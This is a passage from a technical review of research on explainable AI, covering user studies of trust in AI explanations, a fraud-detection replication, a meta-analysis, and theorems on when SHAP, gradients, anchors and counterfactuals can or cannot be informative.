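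Participants who trusted the AI more did worse (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). The AI was wrong half the time, so suspicion helped more than it would with a better model. The correlations don't show that trust caused the mistakes, because careful readers might both catch more errors and give lower ratings. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the unhelpful integrated-gradients highlights made people scrutinise the answers more closely. Participants did take longer with them than with the human highlights, but the suggestion is still a guess.

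Pafla and colleagues also describe an "explanation confirmation bias", in which people judge an explanation by whether it highlights the words they would have chosen. The researchers noticed this bias in themselves when they inspected the machine highlights before the experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against confusing plausibility with fidelity in this way, and the researchers did so even though they knew the difference.

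### Explanations with no link to the model

If the content of an explanation matters, an empty or invented one should work less well than a real one. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) report that Eiband and colleagues had earlier tested "placebic" explanations, which justify a decision without conveying any information, and found that they could affect trust about as much as real explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues then studied "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but have no fidelity.

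Researchers asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision entries had come first or last, using the lyrics and a 20-second clip. Participants then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their answers. The researchers had actually derived these predictions from each participant's own guesses, so that half were right and about half disagreed with the guesses. Half the participants also received explanations from ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to treat a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as the main influence on the prediction. One explanation praised the singer's "emotive delivery", although the AI supposedly knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. No participant pointed out this kind of mistake, and most of those who commented on the explanations found them plausible.

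The explanations did not make people follow the AI more often. Both groups switched to its answer in only about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. People with explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, though only 31 people completed that questionnaire. None of these differences was significant. Since people rarely followed the AI with or without explanations, the experiment can't settle whether invented explanations persuade people. It does show that people can find them plausible. It is also a reason to be careful with questionnaires, since the group that reported more trust had fewer people who switched to the AI's answer.

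Some participants may not read explanations closely enough for the content to matter. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. In one task, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those tested missed it, partly because this was the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice and they had little reason to read on. People took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Even across the whole experiment, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45% of cases.

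Accuracy in this experiment rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. This increase can't be attributed to the explanations, because the figures include people who saw none. People could have improved just by deferring more often to the AI, which was right 73% of the time.

### Generated text about attributions

Many newer systems pass attributions to a language model, which turns the numbers into sentences. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, tested how much the attributions contribute to the resulting text. They trained four models to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use and had three language models explain the forecasts to non-experts, using up to eight prompt styles. For three of the forecasting models, the language models received SHAP values, LIME values or no attributions. For the fourth, a classical statistical model,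 the language models never received attributions. The experiment produced 660 texts.

The judges were also language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. They scored each text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts, and helpfulness. With the classical model left out, the average was 4.28 for texts written with SHAP, 4.28 with LIME, and 4.24 with neither. The only significant difference was in relevance to experts, where SHAP scored 3.97, LIME 3.94 and neither 3.78. Texts written without attributions had the highest average for helpfulness. Scores depended far more on which language model wrote the text than on which attribution method was used.

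These scores are weak evidence about human readers, since no person rated the texts. DeepSeek-R1 also judged some of its own writing, although Lukassen and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores to reduce any resulting bias. The accuracy scores are even harder to interpret, because the instructions defined accuracy as agreement with the supplied attribution values, yet texts whose writers had received no such values averaged 4.49. The judges presumably rewarded other qualities, such as sensible remarks about winter heating. A language model can produce those from the forecast, the input values and common knowledge, much as Wick's reconstructive explainers built a plausible case without following the program's reasoning. The experiment therefore suggests that at least these two judges can fail to detect when fluent text contains no information about what influenced the forecast.

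Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts and heatmaps from methods such as SHAP and LIME, once alone and once with text from GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that could read the images. The text raised agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and reported trust in the model's prediction by 0.26 points. Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and the gains were largest for people who seldom used explanation tools. An earlier version of the experiment, with 63 people and text from GPT-4o, gave similar results.

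Perceived understanding, actual understanding and fidelity are different things. Truss and colleagues did not test whether people could answer questions about the models or catch their errors, and they acknowledge that the text may have created an "illusion" of understanding. They also note that the text can be wrong if the chart is unfaithful to the model or if the language model describes the chart incorrectly. A perfect description of an unfaithful chart would repeat all of its errors, probably more convincingly.

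Some of the text also gave people reasons to trust the system that were unrelated to how it worked. The prompt called for any accuracy improvements reported in the original studies, so the text beside a heatmap of a circuit board mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This could make a reader trust the prediction more without understanding the heatmap any better. In the condition without generated text, the same participants saw each image with only a description of the scenario, the origin of the data and the name of the chart type. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a correct interpretation from that of any fluent and reassuring paragraph, which a third condition with bogus text would have helped to do.

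### Mock models

In a mock-model study, the researchers invent the model's outputs and either make the explanations by hand or derive them from a chosen output. The Eurovision AI and the AI in the first round of the student experiment were both mock models. Spillner and colleagues wanted a student-predicting AI that made enough mistakes to study, but even simple real models were more than 95% accurate, so they fixed the suggestions in advance and calculated explanations to fit them. In the second round, they used a real model with SHAP but limited its training so that its accuracy matched the mock model's.

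The main advantage of a mock model is that researchers can vary an explanation's faithfulness and plausibility separately. With a real attribution method, they seldom know exactly how faithful an explanation is, and they can't easily make it less faithful while keeping it equally plausible.

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, ran an experiment with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to recommend or reject image classifiers. For each classifier, they saw an image with a highlighted region and a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The researchers drew the highlights by hand, either over the part of the image an expert would look at or over an irrelevant part. They assigned either very low fidelity scores, such as 0.05, or very high ones, such as 0.95. Every participant saw all four combinations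 of highlight and score in each of three tasks. The researchers said that all the classifiers were 97% accurate.

The three tasks let the researchers separate the effect of knowledge from that of profession. In the first, participants distinguished two lung conditions on chest X-rays, which the doctors knew how to do and the students did not. In the second, they distinguished male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught only the students to do. In the third, they distinguished monarchs from a similar species, which the researchers taught both groups to do.

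On the X-rays, moving the highlight to the relevant part of the lung raised the doctors' average recommendation, on a scale from −2 to 2, by 1.81 points when the stated fidelity was high and by 1.11 points when it was low. Changing the stated fidelity had smaller effects, 0.82 points with a relevant highlight and 0.11 with an irrelevant one, and neither was significant after a correction for the number of tests. The students who had learned about butterflies behaved like the doctors. The corresponding effects of a relevant highlight were 1.5 and 1.05 points, and fidelity had no significant effect. Knowledge of the subject, rather than anything peculiar to doctors, therefore seems to lead people to judge an explanation by whether they agree with it.

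A doctor can reasonably reject a classifier that relies on the wrong part of the lung, as long as the explanation is faithful. But if the fidelity score is 0.05, the highlight gives almost no information about which part the classifier used, so the highlight's position should hardly matter. The 1.11-point effect is the clearest sign that the doctors were making a mistake. One doctor wrote that the heatmap was more important "than any F value stats", referring to the fidelity score.

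Han and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that laypeople base their trust on fidelity. Only one of the four relevant comparisons found a significant effect, of 0.8 points, among doctors judging butterflies they had not learned to tell apart. Neither the fidelity score nor the position of the highlight had a significant effect on students looking at X-rays.

These results may not hold for real explanations, as Han and colleagues partly acknowledge. Real heatmaps are often blurred and cover both relevant and irrelevant areas, whereas the highlights in this experiment were clearly right or clearly wrong. Real fidelity scores can fall anywhere between the extremes, and different measures can disagree. Most explanation tools don't show how faithful an explanation is, so a layperson who relied on the score here would have no equivalent. The experiment also had no model for the highlights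 to be faithful to, so fidelity was only a number on the screen.

### Average effects on decisions

An experiment can make explanations look more useful than they are if its control group sees neither the explanations nor the model's predictions. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues criticise a 2018 trial for this reason in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. Five anaesthesiologists were better at spotting the risk of low blood oxygen when they had a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation than when they had neither. The trial had no condition with the prediction alone, so the whole improvement could have come from the prediction.

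*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. All the experiments involved decisions that could be scored as right or wrong. People given predictions with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people given no support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 higher than people given predictions alone (0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these differences would be about 8 points and a little over 1 point.

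Even the smaller figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, how it assigned people to groups and whether it excluded participants afterwards. The added benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 (not significantly different from zero) in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, and its interval included zero.

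The type of explanation made no significant difference on average, whether people saw feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples, but it could still matter in a particular task. Haag did not group the studies by how faithful their explanations were, so the average can't show whether more faithful ones would have helped more.

### The fraud-detection study

Whether explanations appear to help can also depend on how closely an experiment resembles the real job. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues asked three professional fraud analysts to review online purchases using a model's risk score and explanations from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for tree-based models. They reported that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But half of the purchases were fraudulent, and they counted every mistake equally.

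Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same merchant and the same three analysts, using purchases the analysts had not seen. They restored the actual fraud rate among reviewed purchases, about 15%, and let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they could at work. They also added two sets of fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each condition.

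The researchers replaced accuracy with a measure of the revenue lost through mistakes:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,\bigl[D_i(\beta + \delta\lambda) + A_i\,\alpha\bigr]}{\sum_i v_i\,L_i\,(1+\lambda)}$$

PDR stands for percent dollar regret, and v is the value of each purchase. D is 1 if the analyst wrongly declined the purchase, A is 1 if the analyst wrongly approved it, and L is 1 if it was legitimate. β is the chance that wrongly declining a purchase loses the sale, and δ is the chance that it loses the customer for good. The customer's expected future business is λ times the current purchase, and α is the cost of letting a fraud through. A wrong decision about a $2,000 purchase therefore counts a hundred times as much as the same mistake about a $20 purchase.

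| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost (PDR) | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and risk score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

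Analysts using LIME had both the highest accuracy and the greatest loss. They approved 85% of purchases, compared with 72% when they had only the data, but caught only 39% of the frauds, down from 49%. Approving more purchases improves accuracy when few are fraudulent, and an analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time. Random features were associated with a smaller loss than any of the real explanations.

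Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations were useful for this job. Only three analysts took part, and they worked through the explanation conditions one after another, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the differences between conditions. The results don't establish that random explanations are better than LIME, or that no explanation could help a fraud analyst. But the earlier benefit did not reappear in a more realistic test with the same people.

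### Proxy tasks and preferences

A proxy task is an easier task that stands in for the real decision. For example, researchers often ask people to predict the model's output from its explanation, because this needs no specialists and has a clear right answer. Buçinca and colleagues compared proxy tasks with actual decision-making in 2020. According to Spillner and colleagues' summary, neither results on the proxy tasks nor people's ratings predicted results on the real ones. With the loan formula, for instance, someone who studied enough SHAP values might learn to predict the lender's scores quite well and still be no better at judging who would repay.

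People's preferences can be an equally poor guide. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,277 people judged whether a person or an AI had written a short post. Some saw only the post and were right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Others also saw a short list of features to look for, written by versions of the language model Qwen 3.6. The researchers had trained one version to write explanations people preferred, using 18,891 human choices between pairs of explanations. Accuracy with that version and four other standard ones ranged from 51.2% to 55.2%.

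Another version, trained on readers' decisions, raised accuracy to 63.8%. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from volunteers who had read a post with an explanation, and used them to build a program that predicted how a reader would decide. They then rewarded the language model for explanations that the program predicted would lead to the right decision. Accuracy improved mainly on posts written by AI. The standard versions tended to point out human-looking features, such as informal emotional language, even in AI-written posts. Another language model judged that fewer than 40% of their explanations for these posts pointed towards AI, compared with 81% for the version trained on decisions.

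That reward did not depend on fidelity. The language model was rewarded for helping readers reach the right answer, whether or not the features it listed had influenced its own judgement of the post. Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined highlights that improved people's decisions without describing the model, and this experiment shows that researchers can train a system solely to improve those decisions. The training procedure also worked on a second task, guessing a speaker's party from a speech in the US Congress, where it raised accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7%. But Shu and colleagues had to collect another 11,615 human decisions for that task, so they reused only the method, not the data on what helps readers.

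## Proofs about what an explanation can tell

Theorists have worked out what a perfect reader could conclude from an exactly computed explanation. They set aside the possibility that readers learn little because they skim the explanation, misread it or trust it too readily. What a perfect reader can conclude depends mostly on what they already know about the model.

### Informative explanations

Günther and colleagues start from a modest requirement: an explanation should let the reader rule out something that the prediction alone left open. Let F be the set of all models that the reader considers possible. Learning one applicant's score narrows F to F_predict, the models that give this applicant this score. Learning the explanation narrows it again to F_explain, the models that would also have produced this explanation. The explanation is informative if the models in F_explain can produce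 fewer patterns of predictions for other people than the models in F_predict can. Formally, for a random sample S of other inputs,

$$\Pr_S\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right) > 0$$

Here F|_S is the set of all lists of predictions that models in F can give for the members of S, and ⊊ means that the first set is contained in the second but not equal to it.

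Suppose a reader knows that the lender's model scores each of the four kinds of applicant, but doesn't know the scores. Learning that an applicant with both advantages scores 6 leaves the other three scores unknown. From the SHAP values of 3.5 for income and 2.5 for history, measured from the all-zeros baseline, the reader can also work out that an applicant with neither advantage scores 0, and that one with only a steady income scores one point more than one with only a good history. But the reader still can't work out either of those last two scores. The formula 3.5I + 2.5H has the same SHAP values and also gives 6 to the applicant with both advantages, yet it gives 2.5 to someone with only a good history, who scores 1 under the real formula.

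High fidelity does not make an explanation informative. Günther and colleagues give the example of a program that explains a prediction by repeating it, as in "Your score is 6 because your score is 6", which is perfectly faithful but useless. An explanation can also be uninformative because the reader already knows enough about the model, as when someone who has the lender's formula receives its SHAP values.

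### A gradient that fits almost any model

The four-applicant loan is an easy case because there are so few possible inputs. Now let income be an amount of money, x, in tens of thousands of pounds. An applicant on £30,000 scores 6, and the gradient is 5 points per £10,000. Most people would take this to mean that an extra £1,000 would add about half a point. But a model that gives practically everyone a 6 can have the same gradient:

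$$g(x) = 6 + 0.001\,\sin\bigl(5000(x-3)\bigr)\,\varphi(x)$$

The function φ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at £30,000 and falls to 0 for incomes more than £100 away. At £30,000 the sine is zero, so the score is 6, and the slope is 0.001 × 5000 = 5. The ripple changes scores by at most a thousandth of a point, and an applicant on £31,000 scores exactly 6.

Günther and colleagues use this trick to prove that gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function. If the features vary continuously, a gap almost certainly separates the applicant from everyone in a finite sample of other people. Any model that gives the applicant the right score can be changed inside that gap to match the gradient the explanation reported, without changing the applicant's score or anyone else's prediction. The explanation therefore does not rule out any pattern of predictions on the sample.

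Some knowledge about the model doesn't help. A limit on how steep the model can be doesn't rule out the ripple, because the ripple is hardly steeper than the reported gradient. Knowing that the model stays within a tiny distance of some straight line is not enough either, although the score and gradient together determine every prediction of a model that is exactly a straight line.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

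SHAP can be fooled even though it uses the model's outputs far from the applicant. Günther and colleagues study the common variant that fills in absent features with values from all applicants. These SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. When features are continuous, a random sample almost certainly contains nobody with exactly the same income or debt as the applicant. A decision tree of unlimited depth can therefore put each sampled person in a tiny box and give that box any score, without changing the scores that SHAP uses.

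The last requirement is that the average score stay the same. Suppose the tree puts four people in separate boxes, each holding 0.1% of applicants, and the score in each box is raised by 3 points. The overall average rises by 0.012. Lowering scores by 0.12 points in another region that holds 10% of applicants cancels this rise. The SHAP values then stay exactly the same, although the four people have new scores. A similar proof works even for models that add up one tree per feature, which is surprising because SHAP recovers each feature's separate contribution in such models.

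Correlation between features can make SHAP uninformative even in a small model. When half of all applicants have both advantages and half have neither, this variant of SHAP gives income half a point more than history. The difference comes entirely from the scores the formula would give to applicants with only one advantage, and no such applicants exist. Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this result for data that lie along a diagonal.

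The inventors of LIME proposed anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule that nearly fixes the model's output, such as "the lender approves 95% of applicants who earn over £40,000 and have never missed a payment". The percentage is the anchor's precision. Günther and colleagues prove that anchors with a precision below 100% are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can put a small box around each person in any finite sample, and the 5% of exceptions could consist of exactly those boxes.

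This shows how strict the definition is. In the proof, the theorist designs a model around a given sample, whereas a real lender's model exists before the next applicant applies. If that applicant comes from the same population and fits the rule, the chance of approval is 95%. That is useful to know, but it doesn't count under the definition, which covers only what the reader can rule out with certainty. Gradients and SHAP values are weaker than anchors here because they come with no percentage, and a reader who wants one has to make assumptions about which models are likely.

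How informative a counterfactual is depends on whether the search found the closest one. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved the same person at £45,000. If £45,000 is just one income at which the lender would approve, the reader learns only about that point, and a sufficiently complicated model could refuse the applicant at £45,001. If it is the closest counterfactual, the reader also learns that the lender would refuse at every income in between. Closest counterfactuals are therefore informative even for very complicated models.

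Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradients, SHAP values, ordinary counterfactuals or non-overlapping anchors is still uninformative for the same unrestricted models. A rich enough model can satisfy each explanation by changing its behavior in only a tiny part of the input space.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) had already proved a related result about a more specific question, such as whether a somewhat higher income would raise an applicant's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's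 attribution must depend only on that feature's function.

The proof is easiest to understand with a model whose only feature is income. The first property forces income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose both scores are 6, so income gets an attribution of 0. Around £30,000, the score might rise with income, fall, or stay flat, because the scores of people on very different incomes can bring the average to 6 in every case. If those people's scores were lower and the average were 4, income would get +2, even in a model where earning a little more lowers the applicant's score.

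The general proof does the same thing one feature at a time. It starts with any behaviour for the model within some range around the applicant, and any number as the attribution. Outside that range, the model continues as a straight line, with the slope chosen so that its average over the baseline produces that attribution. The proof requires that the baseline include some people outside the range and that the set of possible models be rich enough to include models that change slope in this way, as it is for neural networks of moderate size.

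It follows that no rule for reading the answer off the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. Call the rule's worst success rate across all models where the answer is "yes" its sensitivity, and its worst across all models where the answer is "no" its specificity. The theorem is that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss is right 50% of the time when the true answer is "yes" and 50% of the time when it is "no". Always answering "yes" is right 100% of the time in the first case and 0% in the second. A rule based on attributions can't guarantee 60% in both cases.

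This result is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also checked a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with the number a drawn at random from a bell curve. With a fairly spread-out baseline that averages zero, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign from the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. Failures are therefore common in at least one family that isn't contrived.

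The theorem covers integrated gradients and the variant of SHAP that draws absent values from all applicants. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP, but it would need a different proof. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, LIME, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably detect whether a model responds to a small enough change, a task at which SHAP and integrated gradients can fail. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' result. The ripple model does respond at a rate of 5 points per £10,000 to a change of a few pence, but the gradient does not show how the model responds to a change of £1,000.

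Lundberg and Lee presented the adding-up property as a strength of SHAP, but Bilodeau and colleagues see it as part of the problem, because it ties the numbers to the average output rather than to how the model behaves near the applicant. As an example, they cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. This inference is unsafe even for yes-or-no features. If a criterion raises the result by 2 when introduced first and lowers it by 2 when introduced after another criterion, its Shapley value is zero. Liu and colleagues therefore needed further evidence, though they may have been right about those criteria.

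### Ranking correlated features

People often use attributions to rank features by their importance to the whole model, for example by averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values over many inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no such ranking can have all of three properties when features are correlated in a way that lets equally good models disagree about them:

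- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

Suppose the lender records each applicant's income twice, once from payslips and once from bank statements, and the two columns always agree. Training might produce model A, which uses only the payslip column, or model B, which uses only the bank column. The two models give every applicant the same score, but all the importance belongs to the payslip column in A and to the bank column in B.

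A complete ranking has to put one column first, say the payslip column. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts the payslip column first for model B. But a faithful ranking of B's features must put the bank column first, which is a contradiction. Putting the bank column first leads to the same contradiction with model A.

The proof needs only two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues show that such models exist whenever the two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the type of model isn't built to favor either one. Swapping the two inputs of any model that relies more on the first feature produces a model that is just as accurate on average but relies more on the second.

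Correlation alone does not guarantee this, because one of the two features may clearly matter more. In one of the paper's simulations, the order of two features with a correlation of 0.5 reversed in half of all pairs of retrained models when their true effects were equal, but never when the effects differed by 0.2. For a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference in effects, the paper reports a 48% reversal rate in one simulation and no reversals in another, so it is unclear how large a difference is needed to prevent them. On real data, Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

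They checked their theorems in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The main theorem assumes only that the two opposing models exist. Some of their other results depend on axioms about how training works, and Lean can't check whether those axioms are true of real software. One such result is about boosted trees, a sequence of small trees in which each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They derive that the favoured feature of a correlated pair gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is the correlation. The formula gives a ratio of 5.26 at a correlation of 0.9, but when they trained such models, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep. They call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction.

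How much the main theorem matters depends on whether an explanation needs to be stable. Someone who needs to explain one deployed model can do without stability, because models A and B really do work differently. But the conflict is serious for anyone who wants to reuse an explanation's content. A researcher who concludes from model A that payslips are better evidence of repayment than bank statements has learned only about an accident of that model's training. A lender's stated reason for refusing a loan could depend on the same accident.

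### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models that differ only in their random seed, calculating each feature's importance in each model, and averaging the results. If the payslip and bank columns have importances of 3 and 0 in model A, and 0 and 3 in model B, both average 1.5. The two columns tie in the averaged ranking, which gains stability but loses completeness.

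With a finite number of models, the two averages will rarely be exactly equal, so the user needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between two features by its standard error and treat the pair as tied if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96. If one feature really is more important on average, enough retraining will reveal it. Let Δ be the true average difference in importance and σ its standard deviation from one retrained model to the next. The average over M models has a standard deviation of σ/√M, so the chance of getting the order wrong falls to 5% when

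$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

A difference of 0.5σ requires 11 models. For two measurements of tumour size in a well-known breast cancer dataset, the difference was about 0.15σ, which requires about 120 models.

In a simulation with ten features and correlations of 0.9, a ranking from a single model reversed the order of two correlated features 18.7% of the time. Averaging over 25 models cut this to 3.7%. Recalculating SHAP on resampled data without retraining made no difference, because the disagreement came from training, not from errors in estimating the SHAP values.

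Besides taking more computing time, averaging produces an explanation that no longer describes any particular model. Suppose the lender deploys model A and the payslip data become corrupted. The corruption will affect every score, but the averaged explanation gives the payslip column only half of the importance. Caraker and colleagues count a tie as perfectly faithful because it implies no order. That seems too generous, since "equally important" is false of both models. They do advise people debugging a deployed model to look at its own SHAP values, along with a warning that the order might change after retraining.

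They also argue that every method must either follow a single model or report ties, but they exclude methods that report probabilities or ranges. A lender could state that the payslip column ranks first in the deployed model and ranked first in 13 of 25 retrained models. This takes more words than a ranking but includes both facts.

### What else the reader needs to know

The negative theorems assume that the reader knows very little about the model. Günther and colleagues also prove that each kind of explanation becomes informative once the reader knows enough:

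| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Limits on the slope and on how quickly the slope changes |
| SHAP, with absent values from all applicants | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
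| Counterfactual, perhaps not the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A limit on the tree's depth, or a limit on the slope plus the counterfactual's score |

The ripple model shows why gradients need a limit on how quickly the slope changes. Its slope swings from 5 to −5 within about £6 of income. If the slope can change by at most β for each £10,000, then raising income by d (in tens of thousands) changes the score by 5d, give or take βd²/2. With β = 2, an extra £5,000 must add between 2.25 and 2.75 points, which is a useful forecast. With β = 1,000, the reader can be sure that the score will rise only if the increase is smaller than £100. Both cases count as informative, since the definition requires only that the explanation rule something out. Günther and colleagues therefore describe informativeness as necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient.

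A limit on the slope helps with counterfactuals in a similar way. Suppose the lender approves scores of 4 or more, the applicant would score 4.5 with an income of £45,000, and the score can't change by more than 1 point per £10,000. Then the lender would also approve the applicant at any income from £40,000 to £50,000. Without the score or the limit, the reader could rely only on the exact figure of £45,000.

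For trees, a depth limit works by limiting the number of boxes. A tree three levels deep has at most eight boxes, which is too few to put each person in a large sample in a separate box and leave another to correct the average.

The limit doesn't have to apply to the whole model. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient is informative if it comes with a guarantee that it changes slowly within some distance of the applicant. The lender has to give the reader this guarantee, because a reader who sees only the gradient is no better off if the model happens to be smooth.

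Smoothness makes explanations useful near one input, but it doesn't ensure that a short explanation can cover the whole model. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. A surrogate that matched the model on every input would be the same function, so it would have the same shortest program. A surrogate simpler than the model must therefore be wrong on at least one input. This argument alone doesn't show how wrong the surrogate is. The linear surrogate for the loan formula is wrong about every kind of applicant, while a surrogate for some other model might fail on one input in a billion.

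Rao also finds that for functions with limited slope, the complexity of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of features. Roughly, the explanation may need a separate value for each small region of the inputs, and dividing ten features into ten ranges each produces ten billion regions. A model that uses only two of the ten features would need only a hundred, so the bound is a much greater concern for models that use many features.

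### From possible models to trained ones

Most of these proofs show that a misleading model exists among all possible models, but not how often training produces one. A lender's software would be unlikely to learn a ripple a thousandth of a point high beside one particular applicant. But milder versions of the problem don't require a contrived model. Günther and colleagues illustrate their version with a random forest whose decision changes again just beyond the counterfactual.

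Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained neural networks, ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether increases led to a higher average output than decreases. They then checked whether the feature's attribution predicted this result and, in a second task, whether it predicted if the model was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

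The tabular results are fairly strong evidence that people shouldn't use SHAP to decide which way to change a feature. They don't show that the SHAP values were wrong, since SHAP measures something else. The image results are harder to apply because each feature was a single pixel, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, without having measured the networks' complexity, that the local methods did better on tabular data because the networks trained on it were simpler. This would fit Günther and colleagues' theorems.

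Developers could also train models to be smooth. Günther and colleagues cite Serrurier and colleagues, who trained networks with a built-in limit on the slope and argued that the networks' explanations had desirable properties. But Günther and colleagues' theorem implies that limiting the slope isn't enough to make gradients informative, so such networks would also need a limit on how quickly the slope changes. Günther and colleagues' results apply only to tabular data, and they leave text and language models to future work.

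All the theorems about attributions concern a reader who has the explanation but can't run the model. For someone who can, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and testing it directly. Suppose the question is whether the output changes at all when a feature moves by up to δ, and any change that matters reaches at least ε somewhere in that range. If the slope is at most L, then trying n random values detects such a change with probability

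$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raises a false alarm. With a slope limit of 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five tries are enough to exceed 90%. The same slope limit would not rescue SHAP from their impossibility theorem. The drawback is that the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and for ten features it is roughly 20,000. For a question about income alone, however, testing is cheap. Running the ripple model once with an income of £31,000 would return a score of 6, and the half point that the gradient seemed to promise would be missing.

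## Tests on models whose workings are known

Researchers can test how often explanations are wrong in practice by explaining a model whose workings they already know and comparing the explanation with the right answer. They write the model as a readable formula, generate its training data from known rules, or plant a cue in the data that reveals the label. But they disagree about what the right answer is, and their choice can largely determine which explanation method scores best.

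### Models that add up separate contributions

The answer is clearest for an additive model, which computes an amount from each feature or small group of features and adds up the amounts. Under the lender's retrained formula, 3I + 3H, an applicant with both advantages gets three points from each. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, generated 2,000 random formulas of this general kind and tested five methods on them. Besides SHAP and LIME, they used SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features, and MAPLE, which fits a local linear model using a random forest. The fifth, PDP, averages the model's output over other people's values for every feature except the one in question.

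There is no single correct way to divide a joint term like 3IH between its features, so Carmichael and Scheirer put terms that share features into one group and compared only the group's total. In the original loan formula, 2I + H + 3IH, all three terms fall into one group with a total of 6. SHAP's values of 3.5 for income and 2.5 for history would get a perfect score, but so would an explanation that gave income 5.9 points and history 0.1. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report a separate score for how closely the groups match, which would be 0.75 out of 1 for this formula.

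Errors grew as the formulas gained features and interactions. SHAP had the lowest average error, but the averages cover different sets of formulas because SHAP explained 91% of the formulas and LIME only 39%.

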